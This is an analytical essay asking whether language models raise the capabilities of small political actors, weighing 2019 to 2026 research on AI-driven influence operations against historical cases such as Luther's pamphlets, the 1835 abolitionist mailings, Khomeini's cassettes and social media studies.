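# Do language models raise the capabilities of small political actors?

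## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Language models are AI systems that write and answer in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In seconds and almost for free, they can produce a leaflet, a translated press release or a hundred variations on an angry comment, work that used to take somebody an evening. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about the effects. Some expected cheap text to empower propagandists, including people who could never have afforded a campaign before. If they are right, a lone activist or a party with forty members can now do things that used to need an organisation. Others replied that anyone could always write a lie or a manifesto for free, and that the hard part was getting people to read it. If so, most small political actors will publish more without reaching anyone new.

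### The warnings of 2019 to 2023

The argument began with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. GPT-2 was erratic. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought OpenAI's decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. By August 2019, OpenAI was releasing larger versions in stages.

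In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) prompted GPT-3 with extremist narratives and found it much better than its predecessor, GPT-2, at producing extremist text. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the technology. The following year, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns for their report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. It excelled at restating one theme in many short messages and did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The CSET researchers thought governments were the likely users. They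 advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure used to distribute messages, rather than try to work out who or what had written them.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest warning in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Their paper, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), drew on a workshop of 30 experts and defined an influence operation as any hidden or deceptive attempt to sway a target audience's opinions, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. In a short summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, they wrote that falling costs could put such operations "within reach of new actors and actor types". They expected firms that sell propaganda to gain from automating their writing, and foreigners with a weak grasp of their target's language to sound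 more convincing. They called the exercise speculative and listed possible safeguards as well as threats. Later that year, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) modelled what machine-written social media posts would cost a propagandist.

### The reply that text was never scarce

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI makes it cheaper for propagandists to do something they could already do, but that getting a false story into people's feeds still costs far more than inventing it. They wrote in a companion post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

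Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a Twitter hoax in which someone posted an AI-generated image and claimed that a bomb had hit the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon denied the story, but the stock market still dipped. They attribute this to the account that posted the image. Its blue check made it look like a news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the image. An old photograph of a bombing might have had the same effect.

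In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation is already free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. More supply adds readers only if people are looking for falsehoods and failing to find them. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so it is unclear how well the argument holds elsewhere.

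Kapoor and Narayanan's own essay contains a weak point in the sceptics' case. They observe that content matters more than its creator on feeds such as TikTok's, and that some synthetic videos had already drawn tens of millions of views. If a platform awards its audience post by post, someone with no followers and a thousand videos has a thousand chances of being seen, so cheap production does bring some distribution. A reader commenting under the companion post raised a different objection: a model can keep up a separate, continuing exchange with each person it addresses, which a leaflet can't do, however cheap it is. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, claimed more broadly in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI now helps operators to "develop and deliver" content at new speed and scale. The article's example is a Chinese technology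 company, which is quite different from a lone activist.

Evidence up to late 2025 mostly supported the sceptics. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, compared the 2023 predictions with documented operations. The operators were producing more content, faster, but it was poor and few real users engaged with it. However, most of those operations had links to Russia or China, whose governments could already pay for writers, so we can infer little from their weak results about actors who had no writers. Poor quality has since become a weaker reason for calm. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats generative AI as able to improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, and leaves open whether the campaigns shift public opinion.

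### Small actors and what "raising their capabilities" means

A small political actor is a person or group with political aims but without the staff, money or media of a state or major party. Examples include lone activists, new parties with a handful of seats, exile movements such as the one around Ayatollah Khomeini in the 1970s, and "influence for hire" firms, which are small firms that run influence operations for paying clients. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation in St Petersburg that posted over nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, does not qualify. Actors with patrons are harder to classify. A person working alone with a foreign government's money is small in staff but not in resources, and any judgement about what AI did for that person has to take the money into account.

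Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do with the next best tool available. In the Pentagon hoax, a digital artist could have made a better picture in ten minutes, so AI's uplift was a small saving.

The statement that language models raise the capabilities of small actors can mean three different things. The first is that the actor can do more than before. If a two-person campaign that never had a translator now issues its leaflet in nine languages, that is uplift even if some of the translations go unread. The second is that the actor gains on larger rivals. This does not follow from doing more, because the governing party can use the same model and has more people to put the output to work. The third and strongest claim is that the actor obtains outcomes it would otherwise have missed, such as a seat or a repealed regulation. Extra output is easy to document,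 but most people worry about or hope for extra outcomes, and showing those requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the AI.

### From text to political effect

Suppose twenty residents want to stop a waste incinerator. They write a leaflet and put it through 5,000 letterboxes. One household in ten, or 500, reads past the headline. After reading it, one in fifty of those readers decides to attend the council meeting, so ten people turn up. The council may or may not drop the plan.

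Writing the leaflet is content generation, which means producing the texts, images and videos of a campaign. Delivering it is distribution: getting content in front of people, whether through followers, accounts, advertisements, news outlets, networks of supporters or institutions. After that a campaign still has to hold attention, change minds or behaviour, and obtain an outcome. The arithmetic for the incinerator is

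turnout = households reached × share who read × share of readers who act

and the number of leaflets written appears nowhere in it. Cheap text can help by raising the number reached, if a shortage of material was holding that down, or by raising one of the two shares, if the text is better or fits its readers more closely.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, break down the fear of AI misinformation in much the same way. The content has to exist, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them. They call being seen "the main bottleneck". To show that persuasion is also hard, they cite a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

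Some campaigns try to have an effect without persuading anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked eleven invented Russian stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one about a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill thinks the Russians wanted to change what people talk about, because policymakers may take the talk for public opinion. Whether any policymaker did is a separate question. The Russian campaign was not the work of a small actor, and it used influencers to plant the stories in receptive communities, which few small actors can arrange.

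The dispute between the two camps depends on the idea of a binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the result. Adding more of the other inputs helps little. For example, a printer with unlimited paper and one delivery boy who can cover 300 houses a day can get leaflets to only 300 households, however fast the press runs. A second boy would double that. If another printer has the same boy but can afford only 100 sheets a day, free paper triples the number of households reached, and the boy then becomes the limit.

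Some small political actors struggle to produce persuasive material, while others struggle to distribute it. An exile movement may have sympathisers in every town but nobody who writes the local language well, and a language model may help it a great deal. An unknown blogger lacks distribution, and sceptics believe that most would-be propagandists are in the same position. Production and distribution are not wholly separate, since readers may share good material without being paid.

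### The Breakout Scale

Researchers often use the Breakout Scale to compare how far influence operations spread. Nimmo (2020) proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* for people investigating operations that are still running. He starts from where an operator plants a message and looks for "breakout moments", when the message passes to a new community. An operation can move up the scale and back down.

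Category One operations stay on one platform and within one community. Large numbers alone do not move an operation out of this category. In 2017, an operation in Poland generated 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, then fell to nothing within a couple of hours. Reporters described a pro-Trump Facebook network run by a Ukrainian father and his 13-year-old child as massive, but its engagement seemed to come from a single community.

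Category Two operations either reach new communities on one platform or post on several platforms without reaching new communities on any. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and in 2020 the only reactions Nimmo could find came from the network itself.

Category Three operations have broken out on several platforms but have not reached the mainstream press. They seldom stay in this category long, because a story that spreads this widely tends to attract reporters. The conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon passed through this stage.

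An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its message. For example, Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website that an Iranian operation had built.

Category Five requires a celebrity or politician to repeat the message to their own audience, as the actor Woody Harrelson did with a false claim linking 5G phone networks to COVID-19.

Category Six covers operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. Russian military intelligence reached it in 2016 by leaking stolen emails of the US Democratic National Committee, after which the committee's chair resigned.

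Most of Nimmo's examples are the work of states, but Pizzagate appeared to be domestic in origin. Years before ChatGPT, it started on fringe forums and reached Category Six when an armed man went to investigate a pizzeria in Washington.

The scale measures how far an operation's messages spread. Nimmo argues that no one can measure changes of mind while an operation is live, but investigators can observe a message moving from one community to the next, and a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. An operation can therefore rate highly and still fail. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side that it could bring firearms, which was enough for a Category Six rating. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt.

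A low rating can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that some operations do not need a wide audience. Its example is an influence-for-hire service that used invented personas to promote its clients' politics. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported the service in April 2025. If an operator spends months befriending forty members of a local group, an investigator will find almost no breakout to record, even if those members change their views.

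### The evidence and its limits

Historians studying pamphlets, mail and cassettes know how the campaigns turned out, so they can follow each one from its text to its effect. Their choice of campaigns may be biased toward successful ones, because pamphleteers whom nobody read left little to study.

Investigators at AI and social media companies can see inside the accounts they report on, sometimes including the instructions an operator typed. But the companies decide what to publish. Wanless noted in *On Disinformation* (2020) that most of what people knew about influence operations rested on data from social media companies. Each company also sees only activity on its own products. ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before the 2024 US election, but that figure doesn't include any images people made with open-weight models, which anyone can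 download and run without the developer monitoring their use.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a text because the researcher decides at random who reads it, but this removes the problem of getting people to read it. Simon and Altay stress that participants in studies of AI persuasion were paid to interact with the model, and it is unclear how many people would sit through the same conversation unpaid.

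In elections, parties face real opponents and the votes are counted. But voters who see a party's AI-written message are also exposed to its candidates, its rivals' advertising and food prices, so a single election result cannot isolate the message's effect.

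## Three campaigns before the internet: Luther's pamphlets, the abolitionists' mail and Khomeini's cassettes

Copying suddenly became cheaper several times before language models existed, and each time people with little power tried to use it against far stronger opponents. Historians have studied three of these campaigns closely. Martin Luther was a friar who taught at a poor, remote university in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German-speaking and neighbouring lands under an elected emperor. The American Anti-Slavery Society was new in 1835, and most Americans disliked its cause. Ayatollah Khomeini had been in exile for more than a decade when his recorded sermons began to circulate widely in Iran. In all three cases, copies were easier to get than people willing and able to distribute them, and the campaigns went furthest where such people were already in place.

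### Luther, 1517 to 1525

Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. Printing, along with better paper and ink, then cut the price of books by about 85%, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012). Printing was already more than sixty years old in 1517, when Luther wrote his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Roman Church. He circulated them privately at first, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published their own editions.

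Luther's pamphlets sold well, and no copyright law protected them, so any printer could reprint one and keep the proceeds. Carting books over bad roads was expensive, so most works spread when a copy reached a town and a local printer made more. Luther needed neither money nor an organisation for this. Between 1517 and 1520 his 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies. A typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages, which made it cheap to buy and easy to hide. Fewer than one person in ten could read, but pedlars called out the titles and literate people read the pamphlets aloud to others.

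Many towns in the Empire ran their own religious affairs. The campaign won a town when its council abolished the Catholic mass and appointed reforming preachers. Pamphlets alone were not enough to achieve this. A small group of learned priests and scholars usually carried out the local campaign, and many of them already held Church posts and could address the whole town from the pulpit.

In the published *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Rubin estimates that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a simple count across Europe, however, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant. Printers had settled in large towns and bishops' seats, and the Church was one of their best early customers, ordering indulgences, liturgical books and propaganda for war against the Turks. Such towns had more reason than most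 to stay Catholic. In the 2012 version, Rubin adjusted for population, trade, bishops, universities and distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers were based. He found that cities with a press were 9.4 points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear difference for 1530, when pamphlets ought to have mattered most.

Rubin suspected that something he could not measure, such as how many townspeople could read before printing arrived, still distorted the comparison. He therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a town had a press but does not affect its religion in any other way. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the alloys for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles, and a nearby town was more likely to get an early press than a similar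 town far away. Rubin predicted each town's chance of having a press from its distance to Mainz and its other characteristics, then tested whether towns with a higher predicted chance turned Protestant more often. By this method, a press raised the probability that a town was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600.

The jump from no clear effect to 52 points calls for some caution, because the larger figure holds only if nearness to Mainz affected religion solely through printing. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which towns were free cities or bishops' seats, which supports this assumption, but no check can rule out every other link. His estimates also change with how he measures access to print. An earlier draft, Rubin (2011), gave 57.4 points for towns in the Empire within ten miles of a press. It is fairly clear that printing made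 towns more likely to become Protestant, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and Cologne, one of the largest printing centres in Germany, stayed Catholic throughout.

Rubin and three colleagues later studied the people who carried Luther's message. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs Luther's contacts up to the end of 1522, before any town had formally adopted his reforms. It uses 234 letters between Luther and people outside his two home towns, a register of his journeys, and the enrolment book of Wittenberg University, whose students he urged to go home and preach. The sample covers 300 cities of the Empire.

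| Contact with Luther by the end of 1522 | Protestant by 1530, towns with this contact | Protestant by 1530, towns without it | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter from him | 46% | 17% | 13.6 points |
| Received a visit from him | 50% | 16% | 18.6 points |
| Sent students to Wittenberg, 1517 to 1522 | 38% | 7% | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 points |

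The adjustment accounts for whether a town had a press and whether its printers had published Luther, so local printing alone does not explain the remaining differences. When Becker and colleagues also adjusted for each town's position on the trade routes, the result for having received any letter became too uncertain to rely on, while the results for visits and students held up. In another, more telling check, students who had enrolled at Wittenberg before Luther attacked the Church in 1517 made no difference to whether their home towns turned Protestant. If sending students were only a sign that a town was rich or well educated, the earlier students should have predicted Protestantism too.

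Two towns on Lake Constance show what a returning student could do. Konstanz and Überlingen are eight miles apart, about 400 miles from Wittenberg. Both were free of princely rule, had 3,000 to 4,000 inhabitants and had no press in 1500. Konstanz was also the seat of a Catholic bishop, which should have made it less likely to become Protestant. But five students from Konstanz enrolled at Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, studied with Luther, took part in burning the papal document that excommunicated him, and came home in 1523 to join a circle of reformers. He won election to the city council in 1525, and by 1527 Konstanz was Protestant and had driven out its bishop. Nobody from Überlingen studied at Wittenberg in those years or corresponded with Luther. The town publicly burned his works in 1521, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and remained Catholic. Becker and colleagues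 chose this pair to illustrate their argument, so it is little evidence of how often such contacts had this effect.

They also simulated the movement's spread across 328 towns and the trade routes between them, to see how it could have reached beyond the region around Wittenberg. In reality, 68 of those towns were Protestant by 1530. Each run began with seven converted towns, Wittenberg and its nearest trading neighbours. When a town converted only after two of its trading partners had, the movement never spread beyond the original seven. Next they ignored trade and gave each town in contact with Luther a fixed chance of converting. That chance had to be 56% for the total to reach 68, but only 36% of the towns in contact with Luther had actually converted. When they combined the two processes, a chance of about 32% was enough, because Luther's contacts started distant clusters of converted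 towns and trade between neighbouring towns enlarged them.

The simulation doesn't include printing, so it cannot show what the Reformation would have looked like without pamphlets. No one can cleanly separate the influence of the press from that of personal ties either, since a young man in Konstanz may have gone to Wittenberg, and made contacts there, because he had read Luther. In terms of the incinerator leaflet calculation, reprinting raised the number of households reached, and preachers with a pulpit and friends on the council raised the share who acted.

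Luther's opponents targeted people as well as pamphlets. In 1521 the emperor's Edict of Worms forbade anyone to receive Luther and offered a reward for his capture. This ended his travels, so he had to rely on letters and students instead of visits. In the Low Countries, imperial officials empowered magistrates to censor Lutheran books and arrest preachers, some of whom were executed. Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht did not adopt the early Reformation, although all three had personal ties to Luther. Pettegree observes in *Print and the Reformation* that the title pages Luther developed with the artist Lucas Cranach, which advertised a pamphlet's origin, helped sales in Germany but could endanger anyone who sold or owned a copy in hostile lands. Some opponents also had their own networks. *Competing Social Influence in Contested Diffusion*, by Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, examines the scholar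 Erasmus, who opposed Luther's break with Rome, and argues that rival networks of influence can hold back a movement.

Luther also had the protection of the ruler of Saxony. About 44% of all the letters Luther sent went to the ruler's secretary, George Spalatin, who kept the ruler well disposed towards the reforms. Earlier reformers had similar complaints, but the followers of Peter Waldo, John Wyclif and Jan Hus ended up defeated or confined to isolated sects. They lacked the printing press, but they also lacked several of Luther's other advantages.

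### The American Anti-Slavery Society, 1835

By the 1830s, steam-driven presses had made printing much cheaper, and the US postal service reached towns all over the country. The American Anti-Slavery Society used both. Its secretary, Elizur Wright, proposed mailing large numbers of unrequested newspapers and pamphlets to the South. Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant who paid for much of the movement with his brother Arthur, took charge of the publications. He planned to print 25,000 to 50,000 copies a week and set out to raise $30,000. Volunteers looked up the names and addresses of politicians, ministers and businessmen. The Tappans' money makes the society an imperfect example of a small actor, but it had none of a major party's offices, votes or sympathetic newspapers.

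That summer the society sent 175,000 copies out of New York in five weeks, and the whole campaign sent more than a million pieces, according to an extract in Time from J. D. Dickey's history *The Republic of Violence*. If $30,000 paid for the whole million, each piece cost three cents. Literary Hub's *Racists Politicized the US Postal System When They Burned Abolitionist Literature* says that more than 100,000 of these newspapers and tracts went to the South.

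The mailbags reached Charleston, South Carolina, by steamship on 29 July 1835. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, feared that a mob would attack the mail if he delivered the tracts, so he marked them "suspicious" and set them aside. Between ten and eleven that night, a group known as the Lynch Men forced a window with a crowbar and took the sacks. The next evening they burned the contents along with effigies of three leading abolitionists. The historian Richard John, in the BackStory radio programme *How Much Is Too Much?*, puts the crowd at 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. Dickey puts it at 3,000.

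The federal government then let local officials decide. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, had no legal power to exclude the tracts, but he told Huger to use his own judgement, arguing that officials owed an obligation to the laws and "a higher one to the communities in which we live". Most Southern postmasters stopped delivering the tracts. A committee in South Carolina inspected arriving steamships. Elsewhere vigilance committees searched post offices and stagecoaches for stray copies, threatened people who had them and raided the homes of Black residents. In South Carolina and Georgia, several white people were put to death for "association with Negroes".

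Congress argued for months over who should control the mail. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law against sending "incendiary" publications to the South. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a defender of slavery, refused to give Congress that power because he feared that a Congress able to ban tracts could one day also force them on the slave states. *The Post-Office Controversy*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints his committee's report with the other documents. The report held that "to prohibit circulation is, in effect, to prohibit publication". Calhoun wanted the states to decide what was dangerous and federal postmasters to follow their decisions. The minority on another committee replied in its own report that, on this principle, one state could ban Catholic doctrine from the mail and another could ban Protestant doctrine.

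In July 1836 the U.S. Congress passed a Post Office Act that protected the abolitionists' mail less than it appeared to. A postmaster who unlawfully detained a letter, pamphlet or newspaper to prevent its delivery faced a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison and a lifetime ban from the office. But the Act did not define "unlawfully". As Gillman and colleagues explain, many later postmasters general took it to mean that postmasters should not deliver anti-slavery literature where state law prohibited it. The society could print a million tracts and mail them across the country, but local postmasters, who answered to their neighbours, could still decide not to deliver them.

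Whether the campaign failed depends on what the abolitionists wanted. Jennifer Mercieca, a communication scholar who also speaks on BackStory, thinks they expected slaveholders to read the arguments and change their minds, which did not happen. In Dickey's account, Wright wanted from the start to provoke a reaction that would generate publicity, and he got one. The mailing made national headlines and drew more attention to abolition than the cause had ever received. It would probably have rated Category Six on the Breakout Scale, because the president asked Congress for a law against it, even though Southern postmasters were holding back most of the tracts.

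It is harder to say how much support the attention brought. The society's annual report of May 1836 listed about 527 anti-slavery societies, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*. But hundreds had formed in the two years before the mailing, and nobody knows how many would have formed without it. The better argument for a gain is that suppression tied the slaves' cause to white people's own freedom of communication, so a Northerner who cared little about slavery might still object to a mob opening the post. Wiecek's *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy* describes how this link formed through the dispute over the mails and the "gag" controversy of 1836 to 1844 over anti-slavery petitions in Congress.

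Others suffered much of the harm from this publicity. Southern merchants boycotted the Tappans' firm, New Orleans offered a $20,000 reward for Arthur Tappan, and a Virginia grand jury indicted the society's members. But the Tappans remained in New York, while vigilance committees attacked sympathisers and Black Southerners, who had nobody to protect them.

### Khomeini, 1977 to 1979

Khomeini's supporters could copy a sermon on a cassette recorder without a press or a trained operator, and listeners did not need to be able to read. The shah, Iran's monarch, had expelled Khomeini in 1964, and Khomeini spent most of his exile in Najaf, a pilgrimage city in Iraq. His recordings had circulated secretly in Iran for years, and from late 1977, after the shah had relaxed some controls, they became the main link between the exiled religious leaders and their followers. PBS (2004) describes a large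 network of revolutionary students, inside and outside Iran, that spread the tapes along with hand-pressed leaflets.

Photocopiers also helped. After the death of his son, which many Iranians blamed on the secret police, Khomeini wrote a letter calling on the army to liberate the country from the shah. Supporters distributed hundreds of thousands of copies. In Time's *The Unknown Ayatullah Khomeini*, a professor at Tehran University joked that Iranians had fought autocracy "by means of Xerocracy".

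Some of the distribution paid for itself, as Luther's had. People bought tapes in bazaar shops and from street vendors for about $1.25, and a distributor with the latest recording could clear $50 a day, according to Time's *The Ayatullah's Hit Parade*. Clearing that much meant selling at least forty tapes a day. By then vendors were shouting "Khomeini tapes here!" in the streets of Tehran and much of the economy had shut down, so the open trade is better evidence of demand for Khomeini than of what created that demand.

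The mosques mattered more than the vendors. The shah's government had broken up most organised opposition but never managed to break up the religious networks. Thousands of mosques, in villages as well as cities, gave Khomeini's followers places where people already gathered and preachers they already trusted. Khomeini later said that "it was the mosques that created this Revolution", in a speech reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook. He had an interest in saying so, because he was urging intellectuals to support the mosques.

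In *Small Media, Big Revolution*, Sreberny-Mohammadi and Mohammadi draw on ten years of research and their own part in the uprising. They argue that cassettes and leaflets, which they call "small media", mobilised a population under a repressive government because these worked together with forms of communication already deep in Iranian culture. Iranians were used to hearing sermons, so recorded sermons fitted in easily.

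Other opponents of the shah could also copy material cheaply. Liberals, Marxists and the Mujahedin, an armed Islamic-leftist movement, had leaflets, print media and contacts in the universities. *What You've Been Told vs What Actually Happened*, a weak source because it comes from the anonymous website Iran Prism, calls the difference in networks decisive because the Islamists could draw on tens of thousands of mosques and religious halls and the secular groups could not. This comparison comes closer than any other in the Iranian case to holding the technology constant, but it is loose. Khomeini's movement also had a single recognised leader and a message in religious language that most Iranians knew from childhood, and either might have helped it win even with fewer mosques. Nobody has compared Iranian towns with and without the tapes, as Rubin did for towns with and without a press.

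The shah's attempt to stop Khomeini made his statements easier to distribute. In 1978 Iraq, reportedly under pressure from the shah, forced Khomeini to leave, and he settled in Neauphle-le-Château, a village near Paris. KSL's *Khomeini launched a revolution from a sleepy French village* recounts how his aides turned his cottage into a media hub with only telephones and cassette recorders. For several months his statements went from there to Iranians at home. The monarchy fell on 11 February 1979.

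### Survivorship bias

Successful campaigns are overrepresented in the historical record, which is a form of survivorship bias. Someone who knew only of Luther and Khomeini might conclude that cheap copying reliably helps outsiders defeat the powerful, and expect social media to do the same for protesters.

Other efforts with the same technology failed. Peasants across much of Germany rose against their lords between 1524 and 1526, and printers issued more than twenty editions of their demands, the Twelve Articles, but the lords crushed the revolt. Rubin notes that Luther, who had supporters in many of the nearby towns, rejected the peasants' grievances. Printing had also expanded quickly in Italy in the 1470s, but no Italian city in Rubin's data turned Protestant. In 1849, fourteen years after the Charleston bonfire, abolitionists again mailed tracts to South Carolina. A mob attacked the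 post office in Pendleton and burned the tracts on the village green, and the authorities arrested a young man, John Barrett, for distributing such material, according to *Ablaze* (2022).

These failures had different causes. The Pendleton tracts got no further than the post office, which shows a shortage of distribution. The peasants' demands reached a great many readers, but the peasants lacked soldiers and lost to armies. It isn't clear that any amount of print or preaching would have supplied the soldiers.

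Comparing cities can reduce the bias because the sample includes places where a campaign failed. About four in five of the 300 cities that Becker and colleagues studied were not Protestant in 1530, so the researchers can compare them with the cities that were. Within the Empire, such comparisons make it fairly likely that both a press and a personal contact with Luther improved a city's odds of becoming Protestant. Some doubt remains because Luther did not choose his correspondents at random, and a city that was already restless may have been readier to send him students. Becker and colleagues accept that their simulations do not prove cause and effect.

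Comparing towns cannot measure the effect of causes that were present in every town at once. *Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* quotes a list of four factors behind the Reformation: the printing press, Ottoman attacks that distracted the pope and the emperor, the decentralised character of the Empire, and networks of sympathetic students and intellectuals. Towns differed in their presses and students, so researchers can estimate the effects of those two factors, but every town had the same emperor, distracted by the same Ottoman threat. The estimates therefore describe how print spread Protestantism between towns in an empire that was already distracted and divided. They do not show that print would have had the same effect elsewhere, and Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that assumptions from the German case hold for other countries.

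The surviving records are also biased. Counts of early German books include only editions that still exist, and the Thirty Years War was most destructive in largely Protestant regions. Rubin expects the counts to miss some of the printing in Protestant towns and so understate the importance of the press, and he left them out of his main analysis. Luther's letters, by contrast, are overrepresented, because friends treasured them and enemies kept them as evidence to use against him before the pope and the emperor. No comparable archive exists for most of the other friars and professors who wrote letters in those years, so Becker and colleagues cannot tell whether Luther had more contacts than others in his position or was simply better at using them.

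## Newcomers, protesters and fake news sites on social media

Luther relied on preachers and Khomeini on mosques because even cheap copies of their messages needed people to distribute them. Facebook, Twitter and the Russian network VKontakte (VK), which all opened to the general public in 2006, seemed to provide both copying and distribution, since anyone could publish for free and readers could share posts with their friends. Researchers have since measured who gained, and their cases give some idea of what a language model would have added.

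### New candidates on Twitter

About nine in ten members of the US Congress who seek re-election win, partly because voters already know their names. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) studied whether Twitter helped challengers catch up. They followed 1,834 candidates who opened personal accounts between 2009 and 2014, and counted donations under $1,000, since larger donors may have other motives, such as lobbying.

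A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a candidate might join Twitter in the same week as hiring a fundraiser. The economists therefore compared states where people used Twitter a lot with states where they used it little. A good fundraiser should bring in money in both kinds of state, but tweets should bring in more where more people can see them. Their model was roughly

donations = a × (on Twitter) + b × (on Twitter × Twitter use in the state) + the candidate's usual level that month + other factors

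and they relied on b. They measured Twitter use as the share of all web page views in a state that went to Twitter.

After a candidate joined Twitter, weekly donations rose more in states with high Twitter use than in states with low use. The difference was 2.9% in 2009 and 22.8% in 2014. It grew because Twitter use grew, since Petrova and colleagues assumed that donations respond the same way to a given amount of use in every year. Among candidates who had never won a seat in Congress, the difference rose from 4.7% to 41.4% over the same period. The study found no gain for candidates who had won before, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

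These percentages apply to small sums. In the month they joined Twitter, candidates raised an average of $1,534 a week from donations of this size. At 2014 levels of Twitter use, joining brought in an extra $2,565 over a whole campaign if the effect ended after eight weeks, and $7,728 if it lasted until election day. Petrova and colleagues estimate the gain at 1% to 3.1% of all donations to a new House candidate.

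The extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before, mostly in the candidate's own state, and candidates who were already on Facebook gained less. This suggests that people learned about candidates through Twitter, which is a gain in distribution. Campaign spending, television advertising and news coverage did not jump at the same time, so they do not explain the result, although the economists had no separate data on online advertising. "New" covers anyone who had never won a seat in Congress, so the group may include governors and rich businesspeople as well as unknowns.

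Tweets were limited to 140 characters in those years, so writing was hardly the obstacle. Candidates who tweeted more often and more informatively raised more money, and a language model might have helped others tweet that way. But the candidates who tweeted well may also have been better at campaigning in general.

### Protest in Russia, December 2011

Russia held parliamentary elections on 4 December 2011. Observers and voters documented widespread fraud in favour of the ruling party, United Russia, and videos of ballot stuffing spread online while most traditional media ignored the subject. The weekend after the elections, people demonstrated in 133 of the 625 cities studied in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020), which excludes Moscow and St Petersburg.

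Protests might be more common in cities with many VK users because those cities were younger or angrier. To separate cause from correlation, Enikolopov and colleagues used an accident in VK's early history. Pavel Durov founded the network in the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University. He invited its students to join through an online forum and approved each account himself. These students then drew in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore adopted VK earlier, and they still had more users in 2011. The number of students a city sent a few years earlier or later had no such effect.

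The economists therefore used the number of a city's students in Durov's cohort as an instrumental variable for its VK use, as Rubin had used distance from Mainz for presses. They held constant the numbers in the older and younger cohorts. This method assumes that a city's politics were unrelated to whether its students arrived in Durov's years or slightly before or after. The economists' checks support this, since VK use in 2011 had no relation to protests in the same cities in 1987 to 1992, 1997 to 2002 or 2005, before VK existed.

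By this estimate, a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The average probability of a protest across the sample was about 21%. The three economists later published an *Online Corrigendum* to the article, but the figures here come from the original.

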